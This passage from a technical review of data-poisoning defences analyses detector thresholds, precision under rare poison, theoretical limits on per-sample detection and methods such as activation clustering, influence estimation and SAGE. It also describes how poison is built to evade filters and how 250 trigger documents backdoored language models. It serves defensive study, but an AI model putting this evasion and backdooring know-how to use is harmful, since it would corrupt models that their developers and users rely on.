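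The second study also tested three countermeasures. A lower threshold and a longer window each forced the attacker to use more poison. Longer windows reduced the detector's F1 score on ordinary attacks only slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.83. The third countermeasure was a parallel ensemble of two autoencoders, one with a short window and one with a long one, which raises an alert if either detects an anomaly. The table shows how many poisoned sequences were needed to hide a change of each size in an artificial signal.

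| Detector | Change of 0.4 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 2 steps | 5 | 8 |
| Window of 22 steps | 3 | 5 |
| Both in parallel | 12 | 62 |

For the larger change, the attacker needed nearly eight times as much poison to defeat the pair as to defeat the harder of the two detectors alone. Both autoencoders trained on the same poisoned data, so the gain must come from their different windows, which force the attacker to satisfy two sets of constraints at once. The attack still succeeded, and Kravchik and colleagues did not test the pair on the plant data.

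### Setting the threshold

Kravchik and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 in most of their tests, but found that a threshold as low as 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data. The higher threshold gave the attacker room to add poison undetected.

With labelled attacks, the defender can pick the cut-off that best balances detection against false alarms, as Takiddin and colleagues did for electricity theft. This relies on future attacks scoring like the labelled ones. They may not, since CodeGarrison was only 61% accurate on a technique left out of its training.

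A percentile rule sets the cut-off using only clean scores. If the cut-off is the 99th percentile of the scores in a clean reference set, about 1% of clean samples will exceed it, whatever the shape of the distribution. The reference set must be clean, resemble the rest of the data, and be fairly large. With 100 samples, the cut-off depends on the highest one or two scores. Contamination raises the cut-off. If the highest-scoring 2% of the reference set is poison, the 99th percentile falls in the middle of the poison's scores, and about half of the similar poison elsewhere in the data will score below the cut-off.

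Removing a fixed share of the data, such as the 5% with the highest scores, requires no clean samples, but the defender has to guess how much of the data is poisoned. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the rule removes 2,500 images, at least 2,000 of them clean. If 5,000 are poisoned, it leaves at least half of the poisoned images in place, even if the detector ranks every image perfectly.

The last rule uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many scores can lie far above the average. For scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

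P(score ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean, k = 3 and Cantelli's limit is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only 0.13% would exceed that cut-off. Cantelli's limit is much looser because it holds for every distribution with a finite variance. One distribution reaches the limit exactly, with 90% of the scores one-third of a standard deviation below the mean and the other 10% three standard deviations above it. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1%, a defender would need k = √99, which puts the cut-off about ten standard deviations above the mean, and much of the poison might score below that.

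The guarantee also requires the mean and standard deviation of clean scores. Suppose the defender calculates them from the contaminated data instead. If every clean sample scores 0 and a share p of the samples is poison with score d, then the mean is pd and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). The poison therefore lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

(d − pd) / (d√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

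The score d cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how extreme the poison's scores are. With 1% poison, those scores are 9.9 standard deviations from the mean, and a three-standard-deviation rule catches all of it. With 20% poison, the rule catches none, because the poison raises the standard deviation so much that its scores are only 2 standard deviations from the mean.

### Why rare poison makes most alarms false

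Even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. If a share π of the data is poisoned, the precision is:

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

Ghannoum and Ghafari report that CodeGarrison caught 18,335 of 20,000 poisoned samples and flagged 751 of 20,000 clean ones, which gives a detection rate of 91.7% and a false alarm rate of 3.8%. The next table applies these rates to a dataset of 100,000 samples. The paper gives a detection rate of 93.3% elsewhere, but the difference hardly affects the calculation.

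| Share poisoned | Poisoned samples caught | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,838 | 1,878 | 96% |
| 10% | 9,168 | 3,380 | 73% |
| 1% | 917 | 3,717 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 3,751 | 2.4% |

The detector has the same detection and false alarm rates in every row. At 0.1% poison, about one flagged sample in 42 would be poisoned. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely increase that share, because nearly all the flagged samples are clean. KillBadCode finds all the poison, but Sun and colleagues give its highest false alarm rate in one passage as 10.07%. At that rate, its precision on data with 0.1% poison would be 1%. For half of CodeGarrison's alarms to be correct at the same level of poison, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, about one-fortieth of the measured value.

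Low precision matters most when people have to review the alarms or when data are scarce. Deleting the flagged samples from a large dataset can do little harm. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, ran their filter on unpoisoned recordings of spoken commands. It removed 5.5% of them, and the victim model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. The harm could be greater if the false alarms were concentrated in a rare but important group, such as an uncommon programming style.

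### What the missed samples can do

The effect of a missed sample depends on how many poisoned samples the attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models from scratch to find that number. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens.

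The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data, varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. They compared the perplexity of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

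The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. The same was true when the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. However, at least one attack on fine-tuned models does depend on the poisoned share.

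At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, precision is close to zero. If poisoned documents make up about the same share of documents as of tokens, a detector with CodeGarrison's error rates would flag about 25,000 clean documents for every poisoned one. It would also discard nearly 10 billion tokens of clean text. But a reference set of 1,000 documents drawn at random would almost certainly be clean.

The detection rate determines how much of the attack remains. At 91.7%, the number of surviving documents would be:

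250 × (1 − 0.917) ≈ 21

This is only an illustration, because CodeGarrison's rate comes from Java code and the 250 documents are web text. Since 100 documents were too few, the 21 left after screening would probably be too few as well, so the screening would have worked despite its misses. But the attacker could plant more documents. About 3,000 would leave 250 after screening, and somewhat fewer might be enough, since the experiments did not test any number between 100 and 250.

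The calculation also assumes the detector misses each poisoned document independently of the others. All 250 were built the same way, so a real detector might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. These documents should be easy to catch, because long runs of random tokens have a very high perplexity. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, not because it is hard to detect.

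Thebaud and colleagues measured the effect of missed samples directly. They used 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes, including "left", "stop" and a mixed class of other words. The attacker added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings from the mixed class and relabelled them as "left". The numbers of remaining samples below are calculated from the share each filter removed.

| Filter | Poison removed | Poisoned samples left | Attack success rate |
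|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,407 | 99.75% |
| Random removal of 30% | 30% | 3,797 | 99.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 70% | 1,607 | 99.5% |
| Clustering, one round | 99.6% | 23 | 1.7% |
| Clustering, two rounds | 99.7% | 15 | 0.25% |

Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison but barely weakened the attack. To find how many poisoned samples the attack needs, Thebaud and colleagues kept only a chosen number of them, doubling it from one to several thousand. The attack success rate rose sharply with only a few dozen, while the model's overall accuracy stayed almost constant. A detector with CodeGarrison's detection rate would leave about 450 poisoned samples among these recordings, which is far too many. It would have to find 99.6% of the poisoned recordings to leave no more than 23.

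Their clustering filter does this without a clean reference set. A network learns to represent the recordings without using their labels. The filter then sorts the recordings into 1,000 groups and keeps only those with the most common label in their group. Instead of assuming clean reference data, it assumes that poisoned samples are a minority in every group. When the clap was five times louder, the filter removed 0.02% of the poisoned samples and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The recordings with loud claps probably formed their own groups, in which "left" was the most common label.

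## Why well-formed poison escapes sample-by-sample detectors

After training, a GRU classifier or an autoencoder scores each sample on its own, so it can separate clean from poisoned samples only as far as their features differ. If those features overlap heavily, no choice of network can separate the two kinds reliably.

### The limit on judging one sample at a time

Let p(x) be the probability that a clean sample has the features x, and q(x) the probability that a poisoned one does. A detector flags every sample whose features fall in some set A. Its detection rate is the sum of q(x) over A and its false alarm rate is the sum of p(x) over A, so:

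detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ (q(x) − p(x)), summed over x in A

Including a value of x raises this sum if q(x) is larger than p(x) and lowers it if q(x) is smaller. The largest possible sum therefore comes from flagging exactly those values that are more common in poisoned samples than in clean ones. That maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = Σ (q(x) − p(x)), summed over x with q(x) > p(x) = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|, summed over all x

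The two forms are equal because p and q both sum to 1, so the total amount by which q exceeds p equals the total amount by which it falls below p. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums. A detector that decides partly at random multiplies each term by a weight between 0 and 1, which can't increase the maximum. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

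Suppose a detector's only input is whether a code snippet is long, which is true of 20% of clean snippets and 30% of poisoned ones. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.1. Flagging every long snippet gives a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and no other rule using this input has a wider gap between the two rates.

For a continuous example, take a feature that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0 in clean samples and a mean of d in poisoned ones. The two curves cross at d/2, so the widest gap comes from flagging everything above that point. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then:

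TV = Φ(d/2) − (1 − Φ(d/2)) = 2Φ(d/2) − 1

A defender who can accept only a 5% false alarm rate has to set the cut-off at 1.645, where the detection rate is 1 − Φ(1.645 − d). No other rule detects more poison at that false alarm rate, because the ratio of poisoned to clean samples rises steadily with the feature.

| Difference in means | Total variation distance | Detection and false alarms at d/2 | Best detection at 5% false alarms |
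|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 54% and 46% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 93% and 7% | 91% |

With a difference of 0.2, the best possible detector finds about 7% of the poison while flagging 5% of the clean data. If 1% of all samples are poisoned, about 1.5% of the flagged samples are poisoned, so screening is barely better than deleting samples at random.

These figures assume that the defender knows both distributions. A real defender doesn't, so a real detector can fall far below the limit. The distance is at least as large as the measured gap, but a small gap doesn't show that the distance is small. On CodeFooler's renamed code, for example, CodeGarrison used the same features with and without labelled examples in training, and its gap was about 81 percentage points with them and 22 without.

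### What an ensemble can and cannot add

The scores s₁(x), s₂(x) and s₃(x) of three detectors are all functions of the same sample, and so is their average, the result of their vote, or the output of a chain h(g(f(x))). Each of these ensembles therefore flags some set of feature values, and the derivation above applies to that set. Averaging can bring an ensemble closer to the limit than its members by reducing the random error from each network's training, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between clean and poisoned samples.

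If detectors use different features, x has to include all of them. Two independent features, each shifted by 0.2, have a combined shift of 0.2 × √2 = 0.28, which raises the distance from 0.08 to 0.11. Reaching a combined shift of 3 would take 225 such features, so weak evidence adds up slowly.

### Telling groups apart

The same small shift is easier to detect when the defender combines evidence from many samples. A coin that lands heads 54% of the time is almost impossible to tell from a fair one in a single toss, but fairly easy after a thousand. The average score of n independent samples has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a shift of 0.2 in every sample moves the average by 0.2√n standard deviations. With 225 poisoned samples, the average moves by 3 standard deviations, and the defender can detect 91% of such groups with 5% false alarms, whereas the best rule for single samples detects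 7% of poisoned samples.

This works only if something other than the score, such as the contributor's name, groups the poisoned samples together. In a random group with 1% poison, the average shifts by only 0.002, so the defender would need about 2.25 million samples to get the same separation. The shifts also have to point in the same direction, or they cancel out.

The defender must also know the clean average precisely. A reference set of 225 clean samples leaves an uncertainty of about 0.07, a third of the shift. Clean groups can also differ from one another, for example because each programmer has their own style, and a larger group doesn't average that difference away. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which samples in the group are poisoned. If independent poisoned samples have exactly the same feature distribution as clean ones, no group is large enough to tell them apart.

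### How poison can work without looking unusual

Poisoned samples have to differ from clean ones to do harm. If they matched in everything the victim model learns from, content and label together, they would just be more clean data. When the distance between the two distributions is δ, m poisoned samples can be paired with m clean ones so that only about mδ of the pairs differ. At a distance of 0.08, 500 poisoned samples therefore have about as much effect as altering 40. An attacker can make each sample harder to detect by reducing the distance, but a tenfold reduction requires roughly ten times as many samples to have the same effect.

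In most experiments, poisoned samples and ordinary odd samples differ greatly in their combined effect on the model's weights, but the detector doesn't measure that effect. Training adds up the small changes that each sample makes to the weights. Suppose 100 ordinary but slightly odd samples each change a weight by 0.1, up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel out, and the weight typically moves by about 1 in total. If 100 equally odd poisoned samples all change it by 0.1 in the same direction, it moves by 10. A detector that scores each sample by how odd it is gives both sets the same score.

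The attacker's goal also affects how much the model has to change. Lowering accuracy on all inputs requires a large change. Changing the model's answer on one input, or on inputs with a rare trigger, can leave its behavior on nearly all other inputs the same, because few clean training samples are similar enough to those inputs to counteract the poison.

### Poison made without regard to detection

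Early attacks on linear classifiers used the samples that would do the most damage, regardless of how unusual they were. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) showed that such poison is easy to filter. A linear classifier's loss keeps growing as a wrongly labelled point moves away from the boundary, so the most damaging point tends to lie as far out as the attacker can put it. In the paper's two-feature illustration, the most damaging position for a single poisoned point was on the edge of the permitted region, well away from the clean samples of its class.

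The experiments used spam emails and handwritten ones and sevens. The filter measured how far each training sample lay from trusted samples of the same class, using 200 trusted emails or 800 trusted digits. With 20% poison, the classifier's error on digits rose from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter and to about 7% with one. On spam, it rose from 11.2% to 19.5% without a filter, and the best filters kept it at about 11%.

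Samples with randomly flipped labels were harder to catch because their content was genuine. The next table compares the two attacks on spam at 20% poison, using the same filter.

| Attack | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging samples | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The cruder attack did more damage once the defender filtered the data. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attackers must trade off damage against detectability, and that researchers should account for this in the attacks they test.

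### Poison designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) looked for the most damaging poison among samples that the filters would accept. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data, the training procedure and the filters. The attacker can add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, which is about 124 messages for the Enron email collection.

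They used five filters, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of each class. The filters score a sample by:

- its distance from the centre of its class
- its distance from that centre along the line joining the two classes
- its loss under a model trained on all the data
- its distance from a flat surface fitted through the data, which is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder before squaring
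- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The victim was a support vector machine. They ran each filter separately, and the last column gives the error against whichever filter worked best.

| Dataset | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Enron, spam or not | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 29% |
| Dogfish, dogs or fish | 1.3% | 8% |
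| MNIST, ones or sevens | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these defences. Their own attack succeeded partly because its poisoned samples lay close together. A sample with several near-copies is close to its neighbours, however far the whole cluster is from the clean data. The cluster also tilts the fitted surface towards itself, and training strongly pushes a model to fit it. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, since near-copies have the same effect. The two filters based on class centres are harder to distort, because 3% of the data can't move a centre far, so the attack kept its samples within the distance those filters allow.

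In principle, this poison is easy to recognise. Samples packed into a few small clusters barely overlap with the clean data, so the total variation distance must be close to 1, and a detector given the clusters' locations could remove all the poison. The filters failed because they measured the wrong properties. The result is therefore evidence against generic outlier scores, including reconstruction error, and does not demonstrate the theoretical limit.

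The filters still helped by restricting what the attacker could do. Without the filter that measures distance along the line between classes, 1% poison raised the error on ones and sevens to 4%, but with it even 3% poison had almost no effect. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no attack at these levels can do much damage on that dataset if the defender uses both centre-based filters. They designed their attacks to pass all five filters but never ran the five together, so the study doesn't measure how well they would work as an ensemble.

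They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any one sample, could make the attack more damaging. The restricted model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data, and its errors on clean data increased.

Recent studies of code models support both the finding and the explanation. Tsai and colleagues' perplexity detector performed even worse when they designed dead code to evade it. Semgrep's specific rules did better than generic outlier methods on Improta's valid but insecure programs.

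### Poison with correct labels

Koh and colleagues' poison has to pass statistical filters but might not fool a person, because a list of word counts need not correspond to any grammatical email. Clean-label poison has to look right to a person. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) changed a model's answer on one chosen test image without lowering its general accuracy. A single poisoned image was enough in transfer learning, where the victim retrains an existing network for a new task. The attack needed about 50 when the victim trained the whole network, probably because the early layers could then learn features that separated the poison from the target again.

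In 2017, researchers concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than simpler models do. *MetaPoison* (2020) weakened that conclusion by demonstrating clean-label poisoning of networks trained from random starting weights, which the paper describes as the first success of this kind.

Razmi and Xiong's Classification Auto-Encoder uses two signals, a mismatch between label and content and the reconstruction error. A correct label removes the first, and small pixel changes weaken the second. But Koh and colleagues point out that a sample can fool a human expert and still be a statistical outlier. Han and colleagues' 2026 results support this. Their detector found 99% of the clean-label Bullseye Polytope poisons with 0.7% false alarms, even though the images looked well-formed to a person. The total variation distance between poisoned and clean samples in the detector's features was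 therefore at least 0.98. Because the attack predates the detector, the result doesn't show how the detector would perform against poisons designed to evade it, like those Koh and colleagues designed to evade their filters.

### Backdoors in bank transactions

An attacker can also hide a trigger in sequences. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) used bank customers' card histories, where each event is a code for the type of merchant. Their models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, was married, or belonged to one of two age groups. The datasets ranged from 3,890 to 721,580 sequences. They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer, and usually poisoned 10% of the training sequences by adding merchant codes and reversing the label.

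The attacks worked on most but not all combinations of dataset and model. For the smallest dataset, one or two rare codes were enough, while popular codes had to appear four or five times. A rare code is an effective trigger but stands out in a simple count, so the attacker again has to trade damage against detectability.

The word "hiding" in the title refers to how the finished model behaves. A bank might check a new model by comparing its outputs with the old model's on ordinary customers, and Ermilova and colleagues call an attack concealed if the outputs agree. They didn't test whether a detector could find the poisoned sequences in the training data, though one of their designs suggests that it could. In that design, the attacker builds a model with three output layers, one of which learns from labelled examples to recognise poisoned sequences, so that the model misbehaves only on those.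 That layer was right about 99% of the time, but it was trained to recognise a particular trigger, which a defender wouldn't know.

Even undisguised label flips can be hard to detect when the content of a sample does little to predict its correct label, as in these datasets. The clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time on balanced two-class tasks. Suppose an attacker flips labels at random, and a defender flags every sequence whose label contradicts a clean model with 63% accuracy. The rule would flag 63% of the flipped labels and 37% of the correct ones. On digits, with a model that is 99% accurate, the same rule would flag 99% of the flipped labels and 1% of the correct ones.

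### Is it a backdoor or a natural feature?

The total variation limit concerns samples that are hard to tell apart. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises a problem that remains even if the poisoned samples are easy to pick out. A defender may know exactly which images share a feature but not whether an attacker put it there.

Their argument starts from robust statistics, where a small share ε of the data is corrupt and the rest comes from a distribution whose general shape is known. The field's guarantees depend on knowing that shape, and nobody has a comparable description of natural images. If clean images follow a distribution P and poisoned ones follow Q, the defender receives samples from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. Without independent knowledge of P, the defender can't rule out that this mixture is what natural data look like.

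Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats on pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The labels on the altered pictures were still correct, and an unpoisoned dataset could contain many similar pictures. Some triggers exist even without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer".

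They conclude that every defence against backdoors depends on an assumption, stated or not, and that each assumption shows how the defence can fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in a network's internal features | An attacker who knows the defence removes the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
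| Poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Some clean-label poisons do |
| Features shared by many samples are enough for good accuracy | Real data also require rare features |

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature when k other samples with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

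strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor has to be strong at some k, because the trigger has no effect on the model when no training sample contains it and controls the model's output when all the poison is present. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data, and measured how each image affected the model's output on the others. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. The resulting score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 74% to 96% of the time. In most tests they removed the top-scoring 10% of the images and retrained the model. Removing images and retraining raised accuracy on images with the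 trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, almost the same as on clean images.

The method discards a lot of clean data. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, at least 85% of the images it removes are clean. An existing method based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better on six of the eight attacks, but much worse on one clean-label attack. The new assumption also failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison, because half of the poison was enough to install the backdoor, so adding more had no measurable effect. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%. They diagnosed the problem by checking the scores against the known poison, which a defender couldn't do.

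The philosophical point is sound, but it applies to a defender with no outside information. A clean reference set is a sample from P, so if it is large enough to measure how often a rare feature occurs naturally, it can show that hats on cats are too common in the suspect data. Khaddaj and colleagues didn't run any detector on the hat images, so their example shows why a detector has no basis for flagging them but doesn't measure how often real detectors miss them.

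### Limits on real attackers

The strongest attacks assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the victim. Koh and colleagues justify this assumption on the ground that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, but they also tested attackers who were wrong about how the victim trains its model. When the defender used a different loss function or made only one pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters. The filter based on training loss substantially reduced the damage, because the attacker had used the wrong model to calculate which samples would pass it.

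Limited knowledge has made attacks easier to detect in other settings. Ermilova and colleagues cite a 2023 study of bank fraud detection in which an attack without inside knowledge was detected 55% to 91% of the time.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones, but there the attacker trains the model and holds a secret key to the backdoor. Someone who can only contribute data has far less control, so the result doesn't mean that poisoned samples are undetectable.

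Poison also has to be valid data. Word counts in an email must be whole numbers, a program has to compile, and a malware file has to run. An earlier attack, which rounded its ideal samples to whole word counts, never raised the error on Enron above 10%, partly because rounding scattered the samples and made them easier to filter. Koh and colleagues overcame this by accounting for the rounding in advance, so the need for valid data made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. Sun and colleagues' attacker faced a tighter constraint, because a trigger as common as "get" was hard to spot but hardly worked.

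Computing power is a weaker obstacle. Given the data and the model, one of Koh and colleagues' methods took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the error on Enron to 17%. Limits on knowledge matter less for backdoors than for attacks on overall accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe two backdoor attacks from 2017 that didn't require knowledge of the victim's model, and one of them didn't require access to the training data either.

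## Evidence beyond the single sample

The total variation limit applies only to the features a detector measures, so a defender who finds nothing odd in a sample's content can measure other features. A trained model's activations and gradients carry traces of what it learned from the sample. The rest of the dataset may contain near-copies of the sample or known examples of the same attack, and records may show who supplied it. Poison must change the victim model to work, so an attacker can't remove all of these traces as easily as an odd pixel or token.

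### The victim model's activations

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both begin with a victim model trained on the suspect data. The defender runs every sample through it and records the activations of one of the last layers. If an attacker has stamped a white square on pictures of sevens and labelled them zero, the model gives the same answer for these pictures as for real zeros. But it relies on the square for the sevens and on the digit's shape for the real zeros, so the activations may differ.

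Activation clustering sorts the activations of all samples with one label into two groups and flags the smaller group. It assumes that the poisoned samples form a separate group and are a minority of their class. Because it always produces two groups, it will flag part of a clean class unless the defender adds a test of whether the split is real.

Spectral signatures gives each sample a score. For the samples with one label, let hᵢ be the activations of sample i and h̄ their average:

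1. Subtract h̄ from each hᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
2. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, the direction of length 1 along which the rows vary most.
3. Score each sample by its squared distance from the average along that direction: score(i) = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain the model.

The score is useful only if the poison causes the largest variation in the class. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and the poison shifts the activations by a distance D. This adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the direction of the shift. Let the clean activations have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in every other, including that of the shift. With ε = 10% and D = 6, the variance along the shift is:

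1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24

This exceeds 4, so v points towards the poison, and the average score is about 30 for poisoned samples and 1.4 for clean ones. With ε = 1%, the variance along the shift is only 1.36, so v follows the natural variation instead and the scores barely separate poisoned samples from clean ones. D would have to exceed 17 for the scores to separate them.

SPECTRE, a later method, is meant to fix this. It estimates the spread of the clean activations and rescales every direction to the same variance. After rescaling, a variance of 1.36 would be the largest in the example. Han and colleagues compared SPECTRE and activation clustering with their own detector, SAGE, on four clean-label backdoors. Each attack poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining.

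| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering nearly stopped Narcissus, which optimises its trigger, though clean accuracy fell by five points. The defence had no effect on the three "Wicked" attacks, which add a fixed trigger to carefully chosen images. SPECTRE weakened two of the three.

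### Tracing a suspect prediction to its causes

Influence estimation starts from a prediction that someone already distrusts, perhaps after an audit of the trained model, and measures how much each training sample contributed to it. A training step on sample z moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, g(z). If g(z) points the same way as g(t), the gradient for the suspect input t with the label the model gave it, the step makes the model more confident in that prediction. A method called TracInCP adds up this effect over copies of the model saved during training:

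influence of z on t = Σ (η/b) · g(z) · g(t), summed over the saved copies

Here η is the learning rate and b the number of samples per training step.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that this formula often misses poison because networks tend to learn poisoned samples quickly and confidently, and gradients shrink as the loss falls. Suppose the suspect input's gradient is (1, 0), a poisoned sample's is (0.01, 0) and a clean sample's is (0.3, 0.9). The dot products with the suspect input's gradient are 0.01 and 0.3, so the clean sample appears 30 times as influential, although the poisoned sample's gradient has the same direction as the suspect input's. Their correction, GAS, divides each gradient by its length, which gives the poisoned sample a score of 1 and the clean one 0.32.

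To demonstrate the problem, they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained on the mixture classified every test zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the existing estimators consistently ranked these zeros among the five most influential samples. The corrected versions did, and the area under the precision-recall curve rose by as much as 25 times.

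A defender usually doesn't know which input the attacker is targeting. Hammoudeh and Lowd's full method therefore calculates the influence of training samples on many test inputs and looks for an input with unusually many highly influential ones. An ordinary prediction tends to have many weak influences and few strong ones. The defender then removes the samples that most influence the suspect prediction and retrains. In the best cases, the method found all the poison without removing any clean samples, and it also worked against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it.

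The method doesn't require a clean reference set, but the target has to be among the inputs the defender checks. For a backdoor, the defender needs an input that contains the trigger. The method also has to compute a gradient for every training sample at every saved copy of the model, though this still takes far less computation than Khaddaj and colleagues' way of measuring the strength of features.

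### An autoencoder for contributed models

In federated learning, the defender has no training samples to trace. Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on private data and sends only the new weights to a server, which averages them. *FedNIA* applies an autoencoder to the activations of these models. In each round, the server takes the following steps:

1. Generate 100 inputs of random noise, and run them through the shared model and every participant's model.
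2. Average each model's activations over the noise inputs.
3. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct the shared model's averages, with a separate part for each layer.
4. Reconstruct each participant's averages and record the error.
5. Discard every model whose error is more than two standard deviations above the mean error, and average the others.

The noise takes the place of test data, which the server doesn't have. The method assumes that most participants are honest, which would make the shared model a good standard of comparison. In tests on three image collections with 50 participants, of whom up to 20% were malicious, accuracy stayed fairly stable with this method but fell sharply under several other defences. In the label-flipping and altered-sample tests, however, the malicious participants poisoned all their data. Someone who poisoned only a small part of their data would probably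 send a less unusual model.

The threshold in step 5 also limits the method more than the paper acknowledges. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + 2²) = 20% of the errors can lie two standard deviations or more above their mean, and the share reaches 20% only if those errors fall exactly on the cut-off. The server can therefore discard at most nine of 50 models. With ten attackers, at least one gets through in every round, though one bad model among 41 may do little harm. An honest majority allows up to 24 attackers, of whom the rule could remove at most nine per round.

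*FedNIA* judges participants. It doesn't identify a single poisoned sample, so it can't clean a dataset for another model.

### Comparison with known poison

SAGE scores each image by its similarity to a few verified clean and poisoned ones. It needs no model trained on the suspect data and fits nothing to the verified images. Han and colleagues train the network that measures similarity on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset. In each training step, they split a batch into reference images with known labels and query images, and the network predicts each query's label with the same similarity-weighted average that SAGE uses for screening. This pushes images of the same class together.

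Against three attacks without triggers, each at three strengths, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average, and no attack then succeeded in more than 5% of trials. It removed up to 2% of the data, and between a third and half of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this lowered the attack success rate from 30% to 10%.

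The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When they came from every class, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images. When they were drawn at random, it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200, and it needed about five known poisons instead of two to find most of the other poisons.

Requiring two poisoned examples is more demanding than it sounds, because someone has to find them. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random search takes about 200 careful inspections to find two, and it also gives the defender nearly 200 verified clean images. The requirement is more realistic after an incident, when investigators already have some poisoned examples.

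The total variation limit still applies to SAGE, but SAGE uses the known poisons to determine where in feature space to search. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned samples less alike, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They didn't test this, or what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean examples.

### Agreement across a dataset

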